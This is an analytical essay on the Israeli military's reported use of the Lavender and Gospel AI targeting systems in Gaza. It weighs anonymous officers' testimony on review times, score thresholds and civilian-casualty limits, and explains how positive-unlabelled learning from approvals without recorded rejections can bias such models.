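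Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing in Opinio Juris, attributes a slightly fuller claim to Mimran, that the supervising lawyers and the commander reject some machine-proposed targets and return them. The return matters for training because the intelligence staff could then record the rejections.

Neither version includes a rate, and Elliott doubts that the lawyers had time to refuse much. The air force says it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. From Mimran's estimate of at most 50 lawyers, Elliott reckons that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. If each target went to one lawyer, that would leave about 17 minutes per target. This is a rough guess about the busiest days, and lawyers had probably reviewed some of the targets before the war.

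A former US military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments that having a lawyer review every file is good practice but not always possible, and that the lack of such review does not prove a permissive culture. He may be right about the culture, but lawyers cannot reject targets they never see, so his defence also implies fewer recorded legal refusals from the most intense weeks. Cox had taken part in thousands of reviews and recalled several times when his concerns averted strikes that would have killed civilians. A model's developers could learn a lot from those cases, provided someone recorded what was wrong with the original proposal.

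The military evidently reuses its approvals. According to Mimran and Dahan, Fire Factory can use historical data about "previously authorized strike targets" to calculate ammunition, propose timings and set priorities. These are planning tasks, so this does not show that approvals train the software that proposes targets, but it does mean that the approvals are stored in a form a program can read. Mimran and Dahan describe no matching store of refusals, and no source was found on whether the target room keeps refusals or the reasons for them.

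Mimran also warned in AFCEA of teams that rely too heavily on the software, where "if you don't follow the system, you need to explain why". He was describing a danger, not an Israeli rule. Written explanations would supply the information that JINSA found missing in 2021, but requiring them only for refusals would distort the record, because it would give a busy officer a reason to approve.

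## What intelligence officers say about training data, thresholds and review

The most detailed evidence on how analysts handled the software's suggestions in 2023 comes from the six intelligence officers in Abraham's April 2024 report, all of whom had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. He calls five of them A. to E. and attributes many other remarks only to "a source". The *Guardian* ran its own report at the same time, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the paper, so both reports draw on the same witnesses.

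Two American newspapers published their own investigations in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), in the *New York Times*, draws on dozens of military records and on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted by NZ Herald, relies on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

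The six officers said that in earlier wars a "human target" meant a senior commander whom the military could bomb at home even with civilians around, and the list held a few dozen names. After 7 October the military extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior members before the war and didn't know who they were. Analysts could incriminate a few dozen commanders one by one, but not tens of thousands of foot soldiers in a few weeks. According to the officers, the military used Lavender for that job instead.

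### Who counted as a Hamas operative

One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig people out of collapsed buildings. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so many people had some tie to it through their jobs. The source worried that training on these workers' communications would make Lavender more likely to pick out civilians, whatever one thought of the workers themselves.

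Another source asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he draws no salary from the group but helps it with all sorts of things, or if he used to belong and has left. Someone preparing training data has to mark each man as an operative or leave him out, even though an analyst could write a paragraph about him.

The claim that the training data included civil defence workers rests on one anonymous person, although he was closer to the training than anyone else who has spoken publicly. Kingsley gives it some indirect support. After 7 October the military's definition of a target included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and six officers said its databases sometimes held outdated information. Both points concern whom officers could attack and don't show whose data the engineers used for training. A later *New York Times* report, summarised in Ynet's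 *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, describes a database of verified Hamas members that helped predict who else might belong. A verified member of Hamas could be a ministry clerk with no role in its armed wing.

The Guardian published the military's full reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the military describes Lavender's contents as information on "the military operatives of terrorist organizations", and mentions neither civil defence workers nor training data. The military denied using any predictive system of this kind, so it had no reason to discuss what such a system learned from. Later reporting, though, supports the officers' account that a predictive system existed. Three people familiar with the systems told the *Post* that Lavender, developed in 2020, gave each person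 a score for how likely he was to be a militant, and that being named in Hamas files could raise that score.

### Lowering the bar

B. told Abraham that the Lavender score a person needed before officers could strike him changed with demand. On a day without targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more targets. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, about 1.6% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and that the total changed constantly because it depended on where one set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

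B. seems to be describing two different adjustments. Lowering the threshold accepts names further down the same ranked list. Broadening the definition of an operative changes the training examples, so people's scores change once engineers retrain the model. Either would lengthen the list, and an officer who saw only the results might not know which had happened. B. noticed that when the definition was broad, the list included civil defence personnel and police officers, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs". His account of the output therefore matches what the other source said about the training data. The two men had different jobs, which gives their agreement some weight, but both accounts come from the same article.

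Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000. The *Guardian* report *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) describes it more cautiously as the number of potential targets, not deaths, that the database had identified "at one stage" from apparent links to Hamas. Gaza's Health Ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, many of them women and children, so most of the people on a list that long must have survived those weeks. C., who used several of the automated programs, likewise spoke of "another 36,000 waiting".

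The officers disagree about how long the military worked through this list. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah. Other sources said the military gave general approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, which would have been about when, on E.'s account, it stopped bombing most of the people on them. One source said the tracking systems at first held several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank teams and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. He said everyone else Lavender had marked was added only some weeks later.

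Kingsley reports that from November the military halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranked militants who posed no imminent threat. The military would have had little need to lower this limit if it had stopped such strikes, so E. was probably describing his own unit or a lull.

Only B. claimed that officers lowered the threshold on slow days, but there is much better support for the pressure he blamed for it. Eleven officers and officials told the *Times* that the air force went through much of its prewar target bank within days, and five said that many officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. Another of Abraham's sources recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system in one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him at the time, but he later thought it was a serious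 decision for someone of his rank to make.

The military told +972 that no such kill list existed, and told the *Guardian* that it had no policy of killing people at home by the tens of thousands. A database could mark 37,000 people without a policy to kill them all, so denying such a policy does not contradict B.'s account of the number. The military did not discuss scores or thresholds in its reply to the *Guardian*.

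### The hand-checked sample

Lavender was an auxiliary tool at the start of the war. About two weeks in, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and checked each by hand. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the military then authorised its general use. From then on, the sources said, officers were effectively expected to treat Lavender's classifications as orders.

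Nobody has published the sample's exact size, but suppose the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or about 1.7 percentage points. Statisticians usually allow 1.96 standard errors on either side, which is about 3.4 points. The true rate among the people Lavender had selected would then probably lie between 87% and 93%. On a list of 37,000, that means roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people wrongly marked. Checking 900 people would have narrowed the range only to between 88% and 92%, so the sample's size is not its main weakness.

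A bigger problem is that the staff may have counted any affiliation with Hamas as correct, which covers much more than fighting for it. The military told the Guardian that its legal standard is membership of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or direct participation in hostilities. Suppose that 30 of the 270 correct cases were rescue workers or ministry clerks with no part in the fighting. Only 240 of the 300, or 80%, would then meet that standard. Abraham's article is ambiguous about which test the staff used. He describes the check in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere he reports that the remaining 10% did not belong to the military wing at all, which would imply that the staff applied the stricter test.

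The result also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lavender had marked 20,000 people at that point and 90% were militants, leaving 2,000 errors. Officers then lower the threshold, which adds 17,000 people whose data match less closely. If only 60% of them are militants, the list gains 6,800 errors. It now has 37,000 names, 8,800 of them wrong, and its precision has dropped to 76% for the same reason as in the spam filter example. The staff would have needed a new sample each time the threshold changed, and the officers describe only one.

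Even with a fixed threshold, the figure could have gone out of date within weeks because, as one source pointed out, people in wartime keep changing phones. The sample tested the link between phones and people in mid-October 2023, and by December much of the population had fled at least once.

Another source said officers used this result to judge the machine by its overall accuracy. Mistakes "were treated statistically", he said, so an officer who did not know whether it was right about a particular man knew that it was right often enough. This reasoning is harder to accept because the errors the officers describe follow recognisable patterns. They say Lavender misidentified police and rescue workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Analysts could have caught many of these errors by asking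 one or two questions, such as whether the phone had changed hands or whether the man worked for the fire service.

The military did not mention the sample in its reply and only restated its rule that analysts must examine targets independently. If all the analysts had done so, a 10% error rate in Lavender's suggestions would have mattered far less, because they would have removed most of the errors before anyone planned a strike.

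### Twenty seconds

In the best-known part of the testimony, B. said that officers at first checked whether the machine had made mistakes, but later checked only that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the line meant that Lavender had probably picked the wrong person. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human".

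B. also told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The check approved male voices, so it would miss these mistakes, though it could catch a militant's wife using his old phone.

If "dozens" means 60, B.'s checks would have taken 20 minutes a day. In an eight-hour shift, he could have spent eight minutes on each name. He had other work, including estimating civilian casualties, so he may not have had the whole shift for checks. Still, he seems to have spent only 20 seconds on each name because the procedure required no more. At that speed, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 26 shifts.

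The *Post*'s sources gave a much wider range of vetting times, from three minutes to five hours for a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, in a round-the-clock operation of about 300 soldiers. Two of them said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all, and another source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. That source, as quoted by NZ Herald, thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

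In the *Times* investigation, at least eight officers said the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. Sixteen people described Lavender to Kingsley as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which supports the military's use of the word "database". But whether Lavender is called a database makes little difference in a unit where officers treat a listing as proof.

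B.'s figure of 20 seconds is therefore believable for his own post but a poor guide to the average review time. People in all three investigations support his underlying claim that some officers did no real check of identity.

The military told the *Times* that relying on a listing alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. Superiors could do that only if they knew what the analyst had relied on. A former senior official told the *Post* that daily intelligence reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from people, and that he was not sure the people writing the reports knew the difference. He was not describing strike approvals, where the military may have had a better safeguard. The military has not said how often a superior overruled an analyst.

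The check B. described would also have produced very uninformative rejections, because officers turned down women and let the men through. Even a complete record of their refusals would have contained almost no civilian men, the group Lavender was most likely to confuse with militants. None of the officers told Abraham whether anyone kept these refusals. C. said of strikes called off at a later stage that "you don't care", because there was always another target.

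### Fifteen or twenty civilians

An officer who had approved a name still had to consider who else was in the house. The collateral damage limit was the number of expected civilian deaths he could accept without higher approval. It was far above what the military had allowed in earlier wars, though the accounts differ on the exact number. The last row of the table comes from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony.

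| Account | Period | Expected civilian deaths allowed per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsley | Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| Kingsley | From 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 |
| A., in Abraham | Most of A.'s service | Up to 20 for a junior militant |
| B., in Abraham | First weeks of the war | 15 for a junior militant, then 5, then more again |
| Kingsley | From November 2023 | Half the earlier limit for low-ranked militants who posed no imminent threat |
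| Breaking the Silence, in NZ Herald | The war, to December 2024 | About 15 for a low-level Hamas member |

Twenty is the best-supported figure. The *Times* checked the military's orders with officers who knew their contents, and A. had given the same number eight months before the newspaper reported the order. The military classed strikes by four levels of risk, with ceilings of zero, five, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. Fifteen is not one of these ceilings, and may have been a working rule in some units or a number that several people remembered from the same briefing.

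The order of 7 October covered mid-ranking officers' strikes on militants and military sites in general, and it came two weeks before the general approval of Lavender's lists, so the software did not cause the higher limit. Commanders had already decided to attack junior fighters at home and to accept up to 20 civilian deaths in each attack, and they then used Lavender to supply names.

A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called it a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the *Times* that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. The military removed the daily limit on 10 October.

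In April 2024 the military said that officers assess the expected civilian harm and military advantage of each target individually, and that these assessments "are not made categorically". By December it acknowledged to the *Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, citing the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. The two statements are compatible in principle, because an officer with authority to approve strikes up to a ceiling of 20 can still judge each case below it. A. said no such judgement took place. "In practice," he told Abraham, "the principle of proportionality did not exist." Proportionality matters most in strikes on junior militants, because the law requires officers to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and the gain from killing one foot soldier is small.

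Applying a limit also requires counting the people in the house. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the *Times* that officers routinely used a simple model instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared current phone use in each with prewar levels, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as the area around it. If phone use in a sector has fallen by three-quarters, the model estimates that a house with 20 registered residents holds five people, which is within even the strictest limit B. mentioned. But if a family of 12 has moved in from another part of the city, the house actually holds 17, and if the phone network is down, the estimate may be wrong for the whole sector. One of Abraham's sources recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

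The *Post* described a version with traffic lights, which one unit used to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program showed green when it estimated that a quarter or fewer of a building's residents remained, and the case could then go to a commander. A block that normally housed 100 people could therefore get a green light with 25 still inside, above the limit of 20. The commander still had to decide, but the green light could make that number look acceptable.

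From November, officers of the American Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong estimates, according to two senior US military officials who knew of the conversations. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts also urged more drone surveillance. The military did not answer the *Times*' questions about the model. It had earlier told the *Guardian* that it uses various assessment methods to make its estimates as accurate as possible in the circumstances. That is consistent with the *Times*' account of the best cases, in which officers traced the phones of a building's known residents one by one. This could take more than an hour per building, and seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for it when tracking low-ranking militants early in the war.

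### The case for a cold machine

Some of the officers thought the method was right. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October. He told Abraham, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

His comparison is reasonable. An army that gives up such software still has to choose its targets, and in October 2023 it would have relied on exhausted, angry people who might see a militant in every young man. If their error rate was 30%, using a machine with an error rate of 10% would have spared many civilians. No source gives the human rate, so B.'s claim remains untested. His case for the machine also depends on human judgement, because the only evidence that Lavender was right 90% of the time came from human analysts checking a sample. B. could answer that careful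 analysts checking a few hundred cases are more reliable than grieving soldiers rushing through thousands. That may be true, but if so, it would have been better to give careful analysts more of the cases.

Emotion also influenced the machine's output more than he suggests. People chose who counted as an operative in its training data, and people who had just lost friends lowered its threshold when their superiors shouted for targets. A model applies the same rule to everyone it scores, which protects against one soldier's grudge but not against the anger of a whole organisation that controls the settings.

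Another source defended the short review by arguing that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, since in war there is no time to incriminate everyone and one has to live with the margin of error. This would make sense if an error only wasted a bomb, but the civilians in a wrongly chosen house die whatever the rank of the man who was supposed to be there. A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten other people. In 100 such strikes with a 10% error rate, ten houses contain no militant, and if the bombs kill all eleven people in each, 110 people die for no military gain. If anything, junior targets call for more careful checking, because even a correct identification gains so little.

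### How far to trust the officers

All six officers had first-hand involvement, and much of what they said reflects badly on them. B. described approving strikes after 20 seconds and still defended the system, so he is hard to dismiss as a disillusioned recruit out to discredit the army. He said he talked because he had come to think that killing so many Palestinians would drive people into Hamas and endanger Israelis in the long run. Another officer came forward because of a strike seven hours after the last confirmed sighting of its target. By then the man had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building.

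The officers also had a motive to overstate the machine's part, because a man who says he was only a rubber stamp shifts some of the responsibility onto the software and onto whoever told him to use it. Although there were six witnesses, the lowered threshold, the 20 seconds and the explanation of Lavender's most common mistake all come from B., and the account of the training data comes from one other person. Because the witnesses are anonymous, readers cannot question them or tell whether the *Post* or the *Times* later interviewed some of the same people. The soldier who told the *Post* about shortcuts in targeting had a good reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without the government's approval is a crime in Israel.

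The *Times* investigation best protects against a shared mistake, because its reporters saw records and interviewed far more people. Its evidence is strong on the civilian limits and the uneven checks. Claims about how the model works are harder to confirm with this kind of evidence, since an intelligence officer can know what appeared on his screen without knowing how engineers labelled the data behind it. RUSI argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims, including those in +972, unless the military gives outsiders full access to its systems.

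The documentary "Naza", by Abraham and Rachel Szor, has since added more witnesses, but not all of its 24 interviewees are new. The directors told +972 Magazine that they had already published some of the testimony in investigations for +972, Local Call and the *Guardian*. They altered the soldiers' appearances and voices, according to The National's *Naza review* (2026). Screen Daily (2026) describes the interviewees as supplying intelligence or technical expertise for strikes that others ordered, so they can speak with authority about what the military knew before a strike. Some spoke out of guilt or shame, and others out of pride in their work. People with such different motives are less likely to distort their accounts in the same way, but Abraham helped choose and edit both these interviews and the earlier ones.

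The directors' account of the film concentrates on what officers heard before they approved a strike and does not mention scores or thresholds. One officer knew of hundreds of cases in which he cleared the bombing while a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

The directors conclude that killing civilians was itself the purpose. The military rejects that, and the testimony of officers who chose targets and limits cannot by itself prove what the high command intended. But the officer in the film describes a different failure from B.'s. B.'s check was too short to reveal that he had the wrong man, so a more accurate model might have saved some of the people he approved as targets. It would not have saved the family in the film, because the officer knew they were there and approved the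 strike anyway.

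## What a model learns from approvals without rejections

Colonel Yoav called his unit's technique positive-unlabelled learning, which researchers outside the military have published on since the early 2000s. Their proofs and experiments show what a model can learn from a list of approved names, regardless of who is right about how officers used the unit's results in 2023.

The method exists because people often record only one kind of answer. A medical record lists the illnesses that doctors have diagnosed but may leave out those they have ruled out (Hammoudeh 2020). If a doctor rules out diabetes and doesn't record it, a researcher who later reads the file can't tell that patient from one who was never tested. The retired officers complained about the same kind of loss with Israel's rejected targets. Human Rights Watch thinks it likely that the Gospel also uses positive-unlabelled learning.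 It offers no direct evidence, but engineers with a file of accepted buildings and no file of rejected ones would have needed a method like it.

### When the known cases are typical

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave the short proof that much of the field builds on. They had a database of more than 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, and they wanted a model to find others that belonged in it. If asked for examples of proteins that don't belong, a biologist could only answer "all other proteins", which would include the ones the model was meant to find.

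The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that only real positives carry a label, so everyone on a list of known militants is a militant. The second is that the list is a random sample of all militants, so each had the same chance of being on it, whatever his rank, habits or phone. Elkan and Noto call this chance *c*. If Gaza had 30,000 militants and analysts had identified 3,000 of them, *c* would be 0.1.

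Engineers then train an ordinary classifier to tell the people on the list from everyone else. Its score estimates the chance that someone with given features is on the list. To be there, a man has to be a militant and analysts have to have found him, and the second chance is *c* for every militant. Therefore:

chance of being on the list = *c* × chance of being a militant

The engineers divide a man's score by *c* to get the probability that he is a militant. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the engineers can skip this step if they only want a ranking. A man with twice another man's score is twice as likely to be a militant. On these assumptions, a model can rank a whole population correctly without one confirmed civilian in its training data, which is the best argument for using the method.

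The method also works in practice when its assumptions hold. In an artificial test, Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, labelled a fifth of the positives, and estimated *c* at 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples, close to the true value of 0.2. They then tried real protein records, with 2,453 known positives and 4,906 unlabelled ones, and did better than the best earlier method. They trained the model without confirmed negatives, but could measure its performance only because researchers had already checked the unlabelled records by hand and found 348 positives and 4,558 negatives.

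### Turning a score into a probability

A ranking shows which of two people is more likely to be a militant, but not how likely either of them is to be one. To calculate that probability, the engineers need the value of *c*. A man with a score of 0.1 has a 50% chance of being a militant if *c* is 0.2, and a 100% chance if *c* is 0.1.

With 3,000 known militants on the list, *c* is 0.2 if Gaza has 15,000 militants in all and 0.1 if it has 30,000. Doubling the estimate of the enemy's strength therefore doubles the calculated probability that this man is a militant, even though the intelligence service has learned nothing new about him.

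The training data can't settle the question. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, explains that labels may be scarce because positives are rare or because the labellers missed most of them. Without a further assumption, both explanations fit the same data. The data do set some limits, because no score can be higher than *c*. If the highest-scoring group scores 0.15, *c* is at least 0.15, so the man with a score of 0.1 has at most a 67% chance of being a militant. Since *c* can't be more than 1, his chance is also at least 10%, and any figure in between is possible.

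Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by averaging the scores of known positives that the engineers held back from training. They assume that a known positive's features identify him as a positive with certainty. But militants in Gaza live among relatives and neighbours who use the same streets, shops and sometimes phones, so their features will often fit civilians as well, which makes the average too low. If *c* is really 0.2 but the known militants' features fit militants and civilians about equally, their average score will be 0.1. The engineers will take *c* to be 0.1 and calculate that a man with an even chance of being a civilian is certain to be a militant. An error in the other direction is also possible, but overlap between militants and civilians tends to lower the estimate of *c* and so overstate the probability that someone is a militant.

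In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock describes Lavender's score as the probability that a person belongs to a militant group or is close to one. The military could interpret the score as that probability only if it had a good estimate of *c*, and it has not mentioned one in any of its public statements.

The same gap affects how engineers measure errors. Bekker and Davis show that when labelling is random, positive and unlabelled data are enough to estimate recall, the share of all militants whom the model flags. If engineers hold back 100 known militants from training and the model flags 80 of them, recall is about 80%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are militants, is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many of the flagged unlabelled people are militants. Engineers need either *c* or a direct check, such as the manually reviewed sample behind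 Lavender's reported 90%.

### When analysts choose whom to examine

Everything so far depends on random labelling, which the researchers regard as unrealistic. Bekker and Davis write that the assumption "clearly often does not hold in practice". Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) say in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that it is seldom met. Their example is blocklists in computer security, which tend to contain the kinds of attack that are already widely known. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* notes that in medicine, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and how bad their symptoms are.

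Israel's list of known militants was probably far from random too. If, as B. said, the military hadn't routinely tracked junior members before the war, the list would have contained mostly commanders, and a model trained on it would flag people who live and communicate like commanders.

Biased labelling doesn't always make the ranking wrong. If analysts are simply more likely to find the obvious militants than the doubtful ones, the obvious ones get higher scores than they should, but they belonged at the top anyway. Bekker and Davis prove that the order stays the same in this case. Bias can make the ranking wrong when the chance of being on the list depends on something other than how much a person resembles a militant, such as which phones are easy to intercept, which districts an analyst knows, or which searches a computer can run quickly.

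For a file of approved targets, the calculation becomes:

chance of a recorded approval = chance that analysts examine the case × chance that they approve it if they do

A model trained only on approvals learns the product of these two chances. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Pattern A is regular calls to a known squad leader. It is easy to search for, so analysts have examined 500 of the 1,000 people who fit it, and most of those 500 turned out to be relatives, customers and friends. Pattern B is a combination of movements that takes much longer to investigate, and analysts have examined only 500 of the 7,000 people who fit it.

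| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| People who fit the pattern | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Examined | 500 | 500 |
| Approved as targets | 50 | 350 |
| Rejected | 450 | 150 |
| Approvals as a share of those examined | 10% | 70% |
| Approvals as a share of everyone who fits | 5% | 5% |

Engineers who have the rejections can see that pattern B is seven times as good a sign as pattern A. Without the rejections, they have only 50 approvals among 1,000 people in pattern A and 350 among 7,000 in pattern B. Both rates are 5%, so the model gives everyone in both patterns the same score. The 450 people in pattern A whom analysts examined and cleared are unlabelled, just like people nobody has examined.

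Knowing the correct value of *c* wouldn't help. If the approvals are right and the people examined are typical, there are 100 militants in pattern A and 4,900 in pattern B. Analysts have recorded 400 of these 5,000, so *c* is 0.08. Dividing 5% by 0.08 gives 62.5% for everyone, which is far too high for A and somewhat too low for B. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because doubling every number in the table leaves the percentages unchanged.

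The ranking can even be reversed. Suppose analysts had examined 800 people in pattern A and 350 in pattern B, with the same approval rates as before. They would have recorded 80 approvals for A, or 8% of everyone in the pattern, and 245 for B, or 3.5%. The model would rank A first. If a commander asked for the 1,000 highest-ranked names, he would get everyone in pattern A, of whom 100 are militants and 900 are not.

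(The example assumes that the people examined are typical of their pattern. If analysts opened a file in pattern B only when an informant had already named the man, 70% would be too high for the other 6,500. A full record of rejections does not correct for that unless it also shows why each file was opened.)

### Examined cases and random civilians

A model given randomly chosen civilians as negative examples would learn very little about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Engineers could have drawn 10,000 Gaza residents at random and marked them all as civilians, and nearly all the labels would have been right, because most residents are plainly not militants. But a random sample is mostly children, women and old people, and almost any feature separates them from a list of young men in Hamas's armed wing.

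In the example of the squad leader's barber, suppose (again with invented figures) that 80% of militants call a squad leader every week, as do 1% of random civilians and 75% of the people whom analysts examined and rejected. A weekly call looks like very strong evidence if the model compares militants only with random civilians, because it is 80 times as common among militants. But it is almost worthless for telling militants apart from the rejected people, many of whom came to the analysts' attention because of such calls. For that, the model needs some other feature, perhaps whether the calls stop when the barber's shop is shut, and it could find one in the rejected cases.

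With random labelling and enough data, a model would eventually learn about barbers without rejections, because they are all in the unlabelled pile, which would show that many people with this pattern of calls are not on the list. Rejections would only speed up the learning. But when analysts don't choose whom to examine at random, as in the two-pattern example, rejections supply information that the unlabelled pile doesn't contain.

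Without recorded rejections, engineers can use what Bekker and Davis call two-step techniques. They first treat unlabelled cases that are very different from the known positives as reliable negatives, then train an ordinary classifier. One version hides some known positives among the unlabelled cases as "spies" and accepts as negative only cases that score lower than all the spies. This is a sensible precaution against marking a hidden militant as a civilian, but it also means that the barber, who looks a good deal like a militant, never becomes a negative example.

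Rejected cases have their own bias. A model trained only on approvals and rejections would learn that weekly calls to a squad leader are almost no evidence that someone is a militant, which is true among the people analysts examine but false in the general population. If that model then scored everyone in Gaza, it would give those calls too little weight. The engineers would need negative examples from both the rejected cases and the general population, and they would need to know how each case entered the data. A rejection is also only an analyst's opinion, and some of the people analysts cleared will have been militants.

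### Names that should not be on the list

Elkan and Noto also assume that everyone with a label is a real positive, which matters just as much for targeting. This assumption fails if Lavender's training data included civil defence workers, as one of Abraham's sources said.

Occasional mistakes spread evenly over the population would do limited damage. Let *m* be the chance that a man is a militant, and let *d* be the chance that analysts wrongly put a civilian on the list. Then:

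chance of being on the list = *c* × *m* + *d* × (1 − *m*)

As long as *d* is the same for every civilian and smaller than *c*, the score still rises with *m*, so the ranking doesn't change. The scores are closer together, though, and dividing them by *c* makes everyone look somewhat more dangerous than they are.

Putting an entire occupation on the list does much more harm. Suppose again that *c* is 0.1, so that even a group made up entirely of militants would score 0.1. Suppose also that 1,000 civil defence workers share a recognisable pattern of long shifts, constant calls and journeys towards explosions. None is a militant, but 150 are on the list as Hamas employees. Their pattern scores 0.15, so the model ranks all 1,000 above every militant in Gaza. Dividing by *c* would give each worker a 150% chance of being a militant, which is impossible and should alert an engineer. But if the system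 converts scores to a scale from 1 to 100, the workers get 100 and the engineer won't see the impossible figure.

Adding more names under the same definition would only reinforce the mistake. Researchers have methods for handling false positives in training data. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct measurements of a model's accuracy in this situation, given the true proportions of the two classes. Bekker and Davis describe rank pruning, which estimates how many labels are wrong and removes the examples whose labels seem least reliable. It assumes that errors are spread evenly within each class. If the errors all concern one occupation, the mislabelled people's records look alike and make each other's labels seem correct, so a procedure that discards unusual examples will probably keep them.

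Software cannot detect a looser definition of "militant" as a technical error. If the military had decided that a civil defence worker employed by Hamas's government counted as an operative, labelling him one was correct by its own standard, and only someone who disagreed with that standard could say the model had made a mistake.

### Corrections for biased labelling

Most recent research on the method concerns biased labelling. The main idea is to weight each labelled case by 1 divided by its propensity score, which is the chance that a given positive case gets a label. If analysts found only one in ten of the militants of a certain kind, each one they found counts as ten.

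In the two-pattern example, this works perfectly when the propensities are known. Analysts examined half the people in pattern A, so each approval counts twice, which gives 100 militants among 1,000 people, or 10%. In pattern B they examined one person in 14, so each approval counts 14 times, which gives 4,900 militants among 7,000 people, or 70%. The engineers recover both rates without opening any rejected files. But they need to know how many people analysts examined in each pattern, and subtracting the approvals from that number gives the number of rejections. The military would therefore have needed to keep at least a count of the cases it rejected.

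Engineers without such a tally have to estimate the propensities, usually with a second model, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *PUe*. They acknowledge that the estimates can't be entirely free of bias, and warn that setting a propensity too low does the most harm. In pattern A, an estimate of one in ten instead of one in two would turn 50 approvals into 500 supposed militants and raise the pattern's estimated rate from 10% to 50%.

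They deliberately labelled image and medical data unevenly and compared four existing methods with and without their correction. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of one standard method rose from 87.8% to 92.5%. On small photographs it rose from 82.5% to 83.3%, and on data from Alzheimer's patients from 69.2% to 69.4%. All four methods gained least on the Alzheimer's data, where the classes were hardest to tell apart. Three datasets are too few to establish a general rule, but telling militants from civilians who live in the same buildings is likely to be more like classifying the Alzheimer's data than the digits.

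Kumagai and colleagues avoid assumptions about how cases were labelled by requiring a confidence for each labelled positive, meaning the probability that a case with those features is positive. The confidences needn't be exact. Even if the people who supply them are always overconfident, the method still ranks cases correctly, provided they give higher numbers to likelier cases. In the two-pattern example, approvals in pattern A would carry a confidence of 10% and those in pattern B 70%, so the model could tell the patterns apart.

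A targeting unit would have no obvious source for those numbers. An analyst who has just examined a man and approved him will be confident about him, whichever pattern led to his file. He would write 95% beside the 50 approvals in pattern A as readily as beside the 350 in pattern B. The method requires an estimate of how likely the man was to be a militant, based only on the model's inputs and not on the analyst's review. Kumagai and colleagues suggest that an existing classifier can supply confidences automatically, but if that classifier had learned from approvals alone, it would give both patterns the same number.

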